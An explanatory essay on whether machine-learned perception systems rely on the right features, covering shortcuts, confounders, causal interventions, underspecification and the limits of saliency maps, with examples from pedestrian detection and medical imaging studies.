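# Right for the right reasons: checking what a perception system's decisions depend on against expert knowledge

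## What does it mean for a perception system to be right for the right reasons?

A perception system is software that turns sensor data, such as camera images or X-rays, into statements or decisions about the world. For example, it might mark the pedestrians in a road scene or sort photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. Almost all perception systems today are machine-learned. Engineers gather examples with the correct answer for each (the label), and a training procedure adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up applying. To check the model, engineers usually run it on labelled examples kept out of training and count the correct answers.

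A perception system is right for the right reasons if its answers are correct and depend on features of the input that are evidence for those answers. Counting correct answers does not show what those answers depend on. A model may report a pedestrian because of the shape of a body or because of the painted crosswalk under it, and in an image that contains both, the output is the same. Anyone who wants to use the model in another city has to know which feature it relies on. Checking this usually takes both a domain expert, such as a dermatologist or a driving-safety specialist, who knows the subject the system judges, and a perception expert, who knows how the model was built and trained and how to probe it.

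### Two questions about a reason

Here, a reason for a decision is a feature of the input whose change would change the model's output. To find out whether a crosswalk is a reason for detecting a pedestrian, a tester erases only the crosswalk from the image and runs the model again. Deliberately changing one feature like this is called an intervention. If the output flips from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian", the crosswalk was a reason. This definition doesn't require a theory of how the model works internally. It fails when either the crosswalk or the pedestrian's body would be enough to produce the output "pedestrian". Erasing only one then changes nothing, so a careful tester also changes features in combination.

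Whether a feature drives a model's output is a separate question from whether it is evidence of the thing in the world. The two are easy to confuse because their answers tend to agree in ordinary data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) separated the two questions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health records of 25,535 people. They trained a simple model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but withheld body mass index. Then they divided the credit for each prediction among the features in two ways. A calculation that broke the statistical ties between features gave body mass index no credit, which correctly describes the model, since the model never received it. A calculation that kept the ties gave it some credit, because body mass index rises and falls with features that the model used.

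Chen and colleagues defend both calculations, for different purposes. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model uses. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model. In a simulation with 40 relevant genes among 1,000, the calculation that kept the ties recovered more of the 40.

Reviewers of a perception system need to know both what its decisions depend on and whether they should depend on it, and these answers come from different people. A perception expert can establish that the output changes when the crosswalk disappears, but she cannot learn from the model whether the output should depend on a crosswalk. That takes a driving-safety specialist, who knows that people also cross in the middle of a block but cannot tell from a list of correct answers whether the model would miss them.

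A feature can be good evidence of something without causing it. *FADO* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how manipulating a feature in the world would change an outcome, separates that effect from the feature's usefulness for prediction. In perception, the thing being detected usually causes the features in the image. Measles causes a rash, for example, and a doctor rightly relies on the rash to diagnose measles. The domain expert has to judge whether the link between feature and thing will hold wherever the system is meant to work. A right reason also doesn't have to be one that people already use. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) noted in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, developers of medical systems may want to improve on human performance. A pattern that no radiologist has noticed can be a right reason if it comes from the disease.

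### Confounders, shortcuts and legitimate context

Models mostly learn wrong reasons because of how their data was produced. A confounder is a factor in that process that links a feature to the label, even though the feature isn't evidence for the label elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token that staff placed on the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, so the token predicted the label. The hospital was the confounder because it determined both the token and the share of patients with pneumonia.

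A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a link between an incidental feature and the correct label. It works on the training and test data but fails when the link breaks. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately produced one by training a small neural network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. Other researchers use the terms "spurious correlations" or "Clever Hans effect", the latter named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats all three terms as names for one problem.

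A pedestrian's surroundings are legitimate context, rather than a shortcut, when a domain expert would also count them as evidence. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) found that detectors of that period had miss rates 3 to 7 percentage points lower when they also used the image around a candidate. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) reported a larger gain in predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross, where information such as traffic signals and zebra crossings improved accuracy by up to 23%. A crosswalk can therefore be good evidence that a person will step into the road but poor evidence that a person is there, and only someone who knows the task can tell which uses of it are legitimate.

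Current detectors still depend heavily on an object's surroundings. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors on everyday photographs, changing the background while preserving the object's appearance. With a different natural scene behind the object, the number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. False detections fell, so the detectors usually failed by missing objects rather than mislabelling them. Pasting an object into a new scene can leave visible traces, but Zlotnikov and colleagues saw the same dependence in unaltered photographs. The background was a reason for these detections, in the sense used here. It would be a bad reason for a car's perception system to use, because a person in front of an unusual background is as vulnerable as any other.

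### A worked example

An invented example shows how little we can learn from a count of correct answers. A team has 1,000 road frames, 500 of which show a pedestrian. A crosswalk appears in 450 of the frames with a pedestrian but in only 50 of those without one. The team recorded most of the frames with pedestrians in a town centre and most of the others on roads outside it, so recording location is a confounder.

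There are two competing pedestrian detectors. The crosswalk detector reports a pedestrian if and only if the frame contains a crosswalk. The shape detector responds to the shape of a body and is wrong on a tenth of the frames of each kind.

| Frames | Number | Crosswalk detector correct | Shape detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, crosswalk | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Pedestrian, no crosswalk | 50 | 0 | 45 |
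| No pedestrian, crosswalk | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| No pedestrian, no crosswalk | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both detectors are 90% accurate. Each misses 50 pedestrians and raises 50 false alarms, so a breakdown by type of error doesn't distinguish them either. The team then takes them to a district where only 100 of 500 pedestrians stand on a crosswalk. The crosswalk detector finds those 100, or 20%, while the shape detector finds 450, or 90%.

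People cross roads away from crosswalks often enough that designers must account for them. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The engineers left this out, and the investigation does not show that a model had learned a shortcut, but a driving-safety specialist would look for this kind of gap.

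### Three kinds of causal question

The example also helps distinguish three kinds of question. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) ranks them from lowest to highest as association, intervention and counterfactual. Data that are sufficient to answer questions at one level are not, in general, sufficient at a higher level.

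Association describes which things occur together. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x occurs. Here y is the report of a pedestrian and x is the presence of a crosswalk. The crosswalk detector reports a pedestrian in 100% of frames with a crosswalk and 0% of frames without one. The shape detector does so in 82% of frames with a crosswalk (410 of 500) and 18% of frames without one (90 of 500). Its reports are therefore strongly associated with crosswalks even though it does not use them, and an auditor who looked only at these figures would wrongly suspect that it does.

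Intervention concerns what happens to y when somebody changes x, written P(y | do(x)). The team erases every crosswalk from the 1,000 frames, then paints one into every frame. The crosswalk detector goes from 0 reports to 1,000, while the shape detector gives 500 both times. The average causal effect of the crosswalk on the output is the difference between the two conditions, averaged over all frames, which is 1 for the crosswalk detector and 0 for the shape detector. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) applies a measure of this type to models that take in images and text, to find out how much misleading surroundings cause them to report objects that are not there.

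A counterfactual question concerns one particular case. If a detector reported a woman on a crosswalk in a given frame, for example, we can ask whether it would still have reported her had the crosswalk been absent. Pearl's notation is P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. Such questions are hard to answer in medicine because, as Pearl points out, nobody can re-run an experiment on treated patients to see how they would have fared without the drug. They are easier to answer for software, because a tester can run the same model on the same frame with the crosswalk erased. If the model is deterministic and the edit changed nothing else, the result answers the question for that frame. It does not show whether the woman would have crossed there without a crosswalk.

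Researchers often make stronger claims about models than their evidence supports. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) document this in research on the inner workings of language models, where researchers describe correlations as causes. They recommend matching each claim to its evidence, which also applies to perception. A set of edited frames supports a claim about the average effect under the conditions tested, while a single edited frame supports a claim only about that frame. Many popular tools that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output provide only the lowest level of evidence. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most of them compute associations, which can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions that users rarely state.

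### Faithful and plausible explanations

Experts seldom see a model's reasons directly. Instead, they see an explanation, such as a heatmap or a sentence. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. Its sentences will sound right, but nothing ensures that they match how the model made those decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

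This limits what a domain expert can confirm. A dermatologist who finds a heatmap sensible has confirmed that the highlighted border of a mole is evidence of cancer, but a perception expert still has to test whether the model used that border. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies. They ask for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, but researchers have not settled on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different indirect tests can lead to different conclusions.

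### Passing a test by chance

In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) argued that road testing by mileage alone was unlikely to be a workable way to validate self-driving cars, and that adding simulation would not be enough. Machine learning makes validation harder because a learned component's requirements and design are only implicit in its training data, so an inspector has no specification to compare it with. They proposed building observability points into the software, where testers can look at intermediate results, to help ensure that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason".

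Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, collected the faults they had met in safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An excerpt, *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), considers a car that avoids a pedestrian in a test. Detection and avoidance may have worked as intended. But some path planners contain a random element, and the planner may have happened to choose a path that missed the person. Or the car may have responded to something unrelated in the environment that led it onto a safe path. The car passes the test in all three cases. The excerpt concludes that a credible argument will probably have to establish that the car passed each type of test through safe operation and not by luck. It leaves open whether that requires fully solving the problem of explaining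 AI.

Repeating a test exposes a planner that avoided the pedestrian by chance, because it will hit the dummy on some later run. Repetition doesn't expose the crosswalk detector, which passes every time the test takes place on a crosswalk. Varying the test at random helps only if the crosswalk is among the things varied, so someone first has to suspect that the detector depends on it. Changing the geometry of the traffic situation, according to the excerpt, probably does little about a classifier that has adapted too closely to its test images.

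### What "causal understanding" claims

People sometimes say that a system that passes such checks has a causal understanding of the scene. In a modest sense, this means that the system's outputs depend on features that are evidence of the thing in question, and that those outputs stay the same when incidental features change. Interventions can support that claim for the conditions tested. The claim does not imply consciousness or human-like thought, or even that the system can reason about causes, which Pearl said in 2018 the learning machines of the time could not do. The shape detector in the example could be a crude template with no concept of a person and still find pedestrians for a better reason than the crosswalk detector does.

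## Why is a good test score not enough?

Training lowers a model's average error on the training examples, and any feature that predicts the label helps with this, whether or not it is evidence of what the label describes. A pneumonia model that uses the hospital's metal token makes fewer errors than one that ignores it, so training pushes the parameters toward using it. A model will often use both the token and the lungs, because each adds some information.

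The held-out test examples usually come from a random split of the same collection as the training examples. Testing on them can show that a model has only memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a confounder, because the confounder's effect is about equally strong in the training and test sets. For example, if nine in ten of the pneumonia patients in the collection come from one hospital, so do about nine in ten of those in the test set.

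D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out what such a test establishes. Training looks for a model f with a low expected loss,

E<sub>(X,Y)~P</sub>[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an image, Y is its label, ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers and P is the process that produced the training data. A random test set estimates the same average. A good result therefore supports a forecast of average performance on further data from P. It supports no forecast for data from another process, or for a particular group of cases within P.

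### Equal scores, different models

Some datasets make a shortcut almost unavoidable. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs don't show, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and would expect any two models trained the same way on the same data to share it.

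D'Amour and colleagues were mainly concerned with underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with about the same test score. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting parameters, then determine which model the engineers get. D'Amour and colleagues varied such choices in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and the test scores hardly changed. They then ran stress tests, which compare a model's accuracy between subgroups, measure it on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one feature of an input. In every field, models with matching test scores performed differently on the stress tests. This variation points to underspecification, because a fault that the data made unavoidable would appear in all the models.

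A team may therefore have trained a model that relies on the right features but be unable to identify it by its score, as with the two pedestrian detectors that were both 90% accurate. But if models that rely on the right features score as well as those that don't, requiring the right features need not reduce accuracy.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, measured how much image cues that identify the hospital can add to a test score. Their pneumonia model was the one that picked up the metal token. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and an Indiana network. According to labels derived from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed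 signs of pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower when tested on each training system separately, with 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The pooled score was higher than either because a model tested on both systems together gains by sorting patients by hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

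Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The token wasn't necessary, because when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five cohorts of 20,000 patients. Each cohort drew half its patients from each hospital system and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems.

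| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Anyone choosing among the five models by ordinary test score would pick the first, which did worst in Indiana. The Indiana ranking is uncertain, though, because the images included only 39 positive cases. The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in all four unbalanced cohorts and absent in the balanced one.

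### COVID-19 and the source of the images

In 2020 several groups published models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, found in scientific publications' figures and other online sources, and 112,120 negative images from NIH.

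In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports that the models had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from Spain, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset, whose positive and negative images all came from the region of Valencia, but models trained on it fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70. The gap also appeared with simpler models and when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so it is unlikely to come merely from the two datasets defining COVID-19 differently.

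DeGrave and colleagues also changed the images directly. X-rays carry a marker showing the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. In one pair of images, they moved the marker from the positive image to the negative one. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to one in two. Moving randomly chosen patches of the same size usually changed the estimate much less.

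Better data collection reduced the problem. The team assembled a third dataset in which positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. Although it was about a twentieth of the size of the second, models trained on it scored 0.80 instead of 0.70 on the same outside images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a later check of four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast that could reveal the label. The collection compiled by computer scientists contained both, while the three curated by medical professionals contained neither. The check covered only those two shortcuts, so the three collections may contain others.

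### Knees, beans and beer

In the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies, the images contained evidence of the disease. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published a study in December 2024 in which the images contained no such evidence of what was being predicted. They trained standard image networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. The team used more than 25,000 X-rays from a large American study of osteoarthritis, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Medical Independent (2025) reported that the networks had an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

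Both figures are well above guessing, though neither would satisfy a clinic. The researchers attribute them to confounders such as the X-ray equipment and the clinical site, which can predict diet if people in different places eat differently. Sex might explain part of the beer result, since knees differ between men and women and drinking habits may too, but the network would still have learned nothing about beer from the knee. Removing the confounders one at a time was only marginally successful. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill explains that a model prevented from using one confounder will learn another that it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

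In a passage quoted by Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers cautioned that a model able to learn to spot a variable does not necessarily use it when trained for another task. Their result still raises the standard of proof for anyone who reports that a network has found a new sign of disease, because a network can score above chance without finding one.

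### Hospital signatures in large pretrained models

These studies used networks that are small by the standards of 2026. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on a huge set of unlabelled images. It converts each image into a list of numbers, and a much smaller model then learns a specific task from those numbers. In pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, developers might hope that training on slides from many hospitals would teach a model to ignore how each hospital stains and scans its tissue.

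*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested 20 such models on images of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients. It classified each image by a majority vote of the images whose numerical representations in the model were most similar to its own. Depending on the model, the average accuracy across classes was between 93% and 99% for distinguishing tumour from normal tissue, and between 91% and 100% for identifying the medical centre the image came from.

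All the models represented both tissue type and centre, so Grisi and colleagues tested which had more influence when the two conflicted. For each image, they compared its distance to the nearest images of the same tissue type from other centres with its distance to the nearest images of the other tissue type from its own centre. The typical image lay closer to the matching tissue in 13 of the 20 models, and closer to the wrong tissue from its own centre in the other seven. The share of images that were no closer to the matching tissue ranged from about 9% in the best model to 99% in the worst. Four models that all scored roughly 97% at recognising tumours covered almost this whole range, so a buyer could not have used their tumour scores to decide which one to prefer.

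Being able to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that a diagnostic model built on top will use that information, as the knee researchers noted, but there is evidence that some do. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced errors in classifying cancer types to images of other classes from the same centre. Grisi and colleagues deliberately gave the final classifier a shortcut to learn and found that models with a better typical margin lost less accuracy.

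Other results are more encouraging and show that a hospital signature, though common in current models, is not inevitable. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models were fairly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), by Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, mainly at the company Waiv, raised the average of a robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87 across ten models by training them further. One of the ten had grouped images by centre, regardless of whether they contained tumour. After the extra training, it grouped them largely by whether they contained tumour, including at centres that the training had not covered.

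### Is reliability all that matters?

A critic could accept all these findings and still deny that anyone needs to examine a model's reasons, because the fault in each case lay in the test data. On this view, if the developers had tested on the patients the model would serve, the score would have been right, whatever the model relied on. Hospitals likewise trust a radiologist because of her record, even if she can't explain why a shadow looks wrong to her. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials showed that the drugs work. A few medical AI systems have also shown meaningful benefit in prospective clinical trials, as DeGrave notes. An analysis of a model's reasons can't replace such a trial, because the trial measures what happens to patients.

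If the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on, the score is a fair estimate of its average accuracy, and a shortcut that works in the test will work in use. But it is hard to know that the two match. No test set resembles future use in every respect, and most of the differences are harmless. To tell which ones are harmful, a hospital has to know something about what the model's output depends on.

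Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain. Zech and colleagues point out that drains frequently appear in the NIH images labelled with this condition. A model could learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not yet received one, who are the people in need of a diagnosis. A test on untreated patients would reveal the fault, but somebody has to think of the drain before they know to run that test.

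Testing at other hospitals, called external validation, can reveal some shortcuts, as it did for the pneumonia and COVID-19 models. It cannot reveal a shortcut that also works at the other hospitals, such as relying on chest drains, which are used everywhere. In each of the first two COVID-19 datasets, a higher proportion of men than women tested positive, and networks could recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray both at their own hospitals and at outside ones. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that some of the performance that remained in their external test may also have come from shortcuts.

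The result of testing a model at another hospital can also depend on which hospital is chosen. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on NIH data alone. It scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana, not a significant difference, but 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A developer who could test it only in Indiana would have missed the drop at Mount Sinai and judged the model sound.

Conditions also change after the test. Hospitals replace scanners, and a network that can tell when an X-ray was taken is evidently sensitive to such changes. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia. A network identified which of the two an X-ray came from without a single error. If a model relied on that difference and the hospital replaced the machines, the model's accuracy could drop even though the patients were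 the same. Sometimes the new system itself causes the change. For example, doctors who consult a model before they judge a mole will not yet have drawn the ink marks around it.

Rare cases are a problem even when a system is used in the conditions it was tested in. Suppose one road frame in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair. A random test set of 100,000 frames then contains about ten such frames, and a detector that misses all ten loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Finding all ten is also weak evidence of reliability, because a detector that misses a quarter of wheelchair users would still do so about 6% of the time (0.75<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.056). Collecting more wheelchair frames solves this problem for wheelchairs, but not for rare cases that nobody has listed. For those, a tester has to reason from what the detector responds to.

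A good record justifies less trust in a network than in a person. A radiologist's record supports trust at a new hospital partly because her colleagues know roughly how people learn to read X-rays, and would be astonished if she had been diagnosing pneumonia from the metal token. Nobody can assume that a network hasn't done this. The radiologist who earned the record is also the one who will work at the new hospital, whereas a developer who retrains a model with a new random seed may get one that behaves differently in use, even if the test score is the same.

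### When testing on independent data is enough

Not every system needs its reasons inspected, however. A bottling plant might use a fixed camera to reject cracked bottles. The plant can test the model on a random sample of its own bottles, keep checking a few by hand every day, and retest whenever it changes the lighting or the supplier. If the model relies on a reflection that happens to accompany cracks, the daily checks will show when the two stops occurring together, and the damage by then will be some broken glass. Testing is enough here because the sample comes from the actual conditions of use, the plant would notice a change in time, and no rare type of error is catastrophic.

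A medical system also has to be tested on cases as it will receive them in practice, before anyone has treated the patient or marked the image. The results have to hold within each hospital and for each group of patients who matter, since a pooled AUC of 0.931 was of little use to a doctor at NIH, where the same model scored 0.733. If the developer wants to sell the system to new hospitals, the relevant sample size is the number of hospitals, which was three for Zech and colleagues despite their 158,323 X-rays. They recommended prospective tests at a variety of sites under real conditions of use.

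## What can heatmaps and concept scores reveal about a decision?

When test scores don't show what a model relies on, a perception expert can look for clues inside the model with two common kinds of tool. An attribution map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. A concept score measures how an output responds to a concept, which is a feature people can name, such as "ruler in the image" or "irregular border". Both take fairly little compute and give a domain expert something to judge. But neither involves removing the ruler from the image and running the model again, so the clues they provide still need confirming.

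### How an attribution map is made

An image model takes a list of pixel values x and computes a score S(x) for a class such as "melanoma". The simplest attribution map is the gradient,

E<sub>grad</sub>(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which contains one number per pixel: the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. To make the map, software runs the image through the network, picks the score of one class, works backwards through the layers to find the derivative for every pixel, and colours each pixel accordingly.

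A gradient describes only tiny changes, and this can hide an important feature. Imagine a model with a single input x, whose score equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients address this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x̄, often an all-black image, to the actual image:

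E<sub>IG</sub>(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the difference between the score at x and the score at the baseline. For any number of pixels, the attributions add up to this difference, S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness.

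Several other methods modify the gradient. Grad-CAM, which is popular in medical imaging, uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. That layer's grid is coarser than the image's pixels, so the heatmaps show soft blobs. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network.

### Where, but not what

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a decision lies, but not which feature there mattered. *Signal or noise*, a study of attribution methods for electrocardiograms, gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, a bump that follows the main spike of each heartbeat. The model might be using the wave's height, its shape, or the length of the interval that ends with it. Similarly, a bright spot on the edge of a mole could reflect outline, colour or skin texture.

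Some features are spread across the whole image. If a model relies on the lighting or a reddish tint in a photograph of a mole, the evidence is in every pixel, including those of the mole. A dermatologist who sees the mole highlighted may approve of a decision that depended on the tint. Similarly, Zech and colleagues found hospital signatures across most of the X-ray, so a heatmap that highlights the lungs doesn't rule out that the model was recognising the hospital from that region.

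A map can also be correct and still mislead a domain expert. Suppose a model estimates how dark a mole is and corrects for lighting by subtracting the brightness of the surrounding skin. Skin brightness by itself is unrelated to cancer, but changing it changes the output, so the decision depends on it. A map that highlights the skin is therefore correct, but a dermatologist could easily mistake the skin for a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods, including integrated gradients, that give credit to such variables, which have no statistical link to the label.

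Maps also vary between models that perform equally well. In the electrocardiogram study, networks that differed only in their random seed produced maps with an average correlation of 0.52. The maps may still be right, since D'Amour and colleagues showed that equally accurate networks can rely on different features. But each map describes only one trained network, so a developer who retrains the model has to make the maps again.

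### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map of the same image after each step. A map that describes what a network has learned should change completely once those weights are gone. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same.

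In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and needs no training. A bird's outline looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so the researchers warn against judging maps by eye.

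With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the weights in several layers were randomized, partly because the formula multiplies the gradients by the image itself. But the signs of the attributions, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This change isn't visible in a map that shows only the size of each attribution.

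Two replies narrowed the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified responded to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. An image with one prominent object makes a weak test, because a good map and an edge detector would both highlight the object. The study therefore used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Failing the original check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. A map that passes the check depends on the weights but can still highlight the wrong pixels.

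### An impossibility result

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection to integrated gradients and to SHAP, a widely used method that divides the credit for an output among the features. In the single-input model above, completeness forces the attribution to equal S(x) − S(x̄), whatever the model does near x. At x = 2 the attribution is 1, although moving the input a little has no effect on the score. In a second model, the score rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls at the same rate, reaching 0 at x = 2. Its attribution at x = 2 is 0, although every small change to the input changes the score.

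The theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature receives the attribution it would have had alone. Suppose an auditor uses such an attribution to decide whether a model responds to changes in a watermark. Sensitivity is her chance of being right about a model that does respond, and specificity is her chance of being right about one that does not, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

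specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the attribution doesn't guarantee that she will do better than chance. The proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the range of changes she cares about, and a class of models flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

A guarantee about the worst-case model might matter little in practice if attributions work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could identify the features to which a network was unusually sensitive, and whether they could predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did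 much better on tabular data, but they were also close to chance on images.

But the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, and reviewers usually want to know about whole objects. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but the experiments don't show how often a map would mislead someone who asks whether a ruler matters more than a mole. The practical advice is to define the question, then run the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so it helps to start with a few suspected features.

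### Overlap with radiologists' markings

Another way to evaluate a heatmap is to compare it with the area an expert marked. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta tested seven methods this way on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose on X-rays. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

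Later results vary widely. A common measure is intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the heatmap and the marking by the total area they cover. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average of 0.72 for Grad-CAM on 912 lung scans. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports an average of 0.08, which is too little overlap to support its claim that the agreement between its heatmaps and known signs of disease is "compelling evidence" that the model had learned legitimate patterns.

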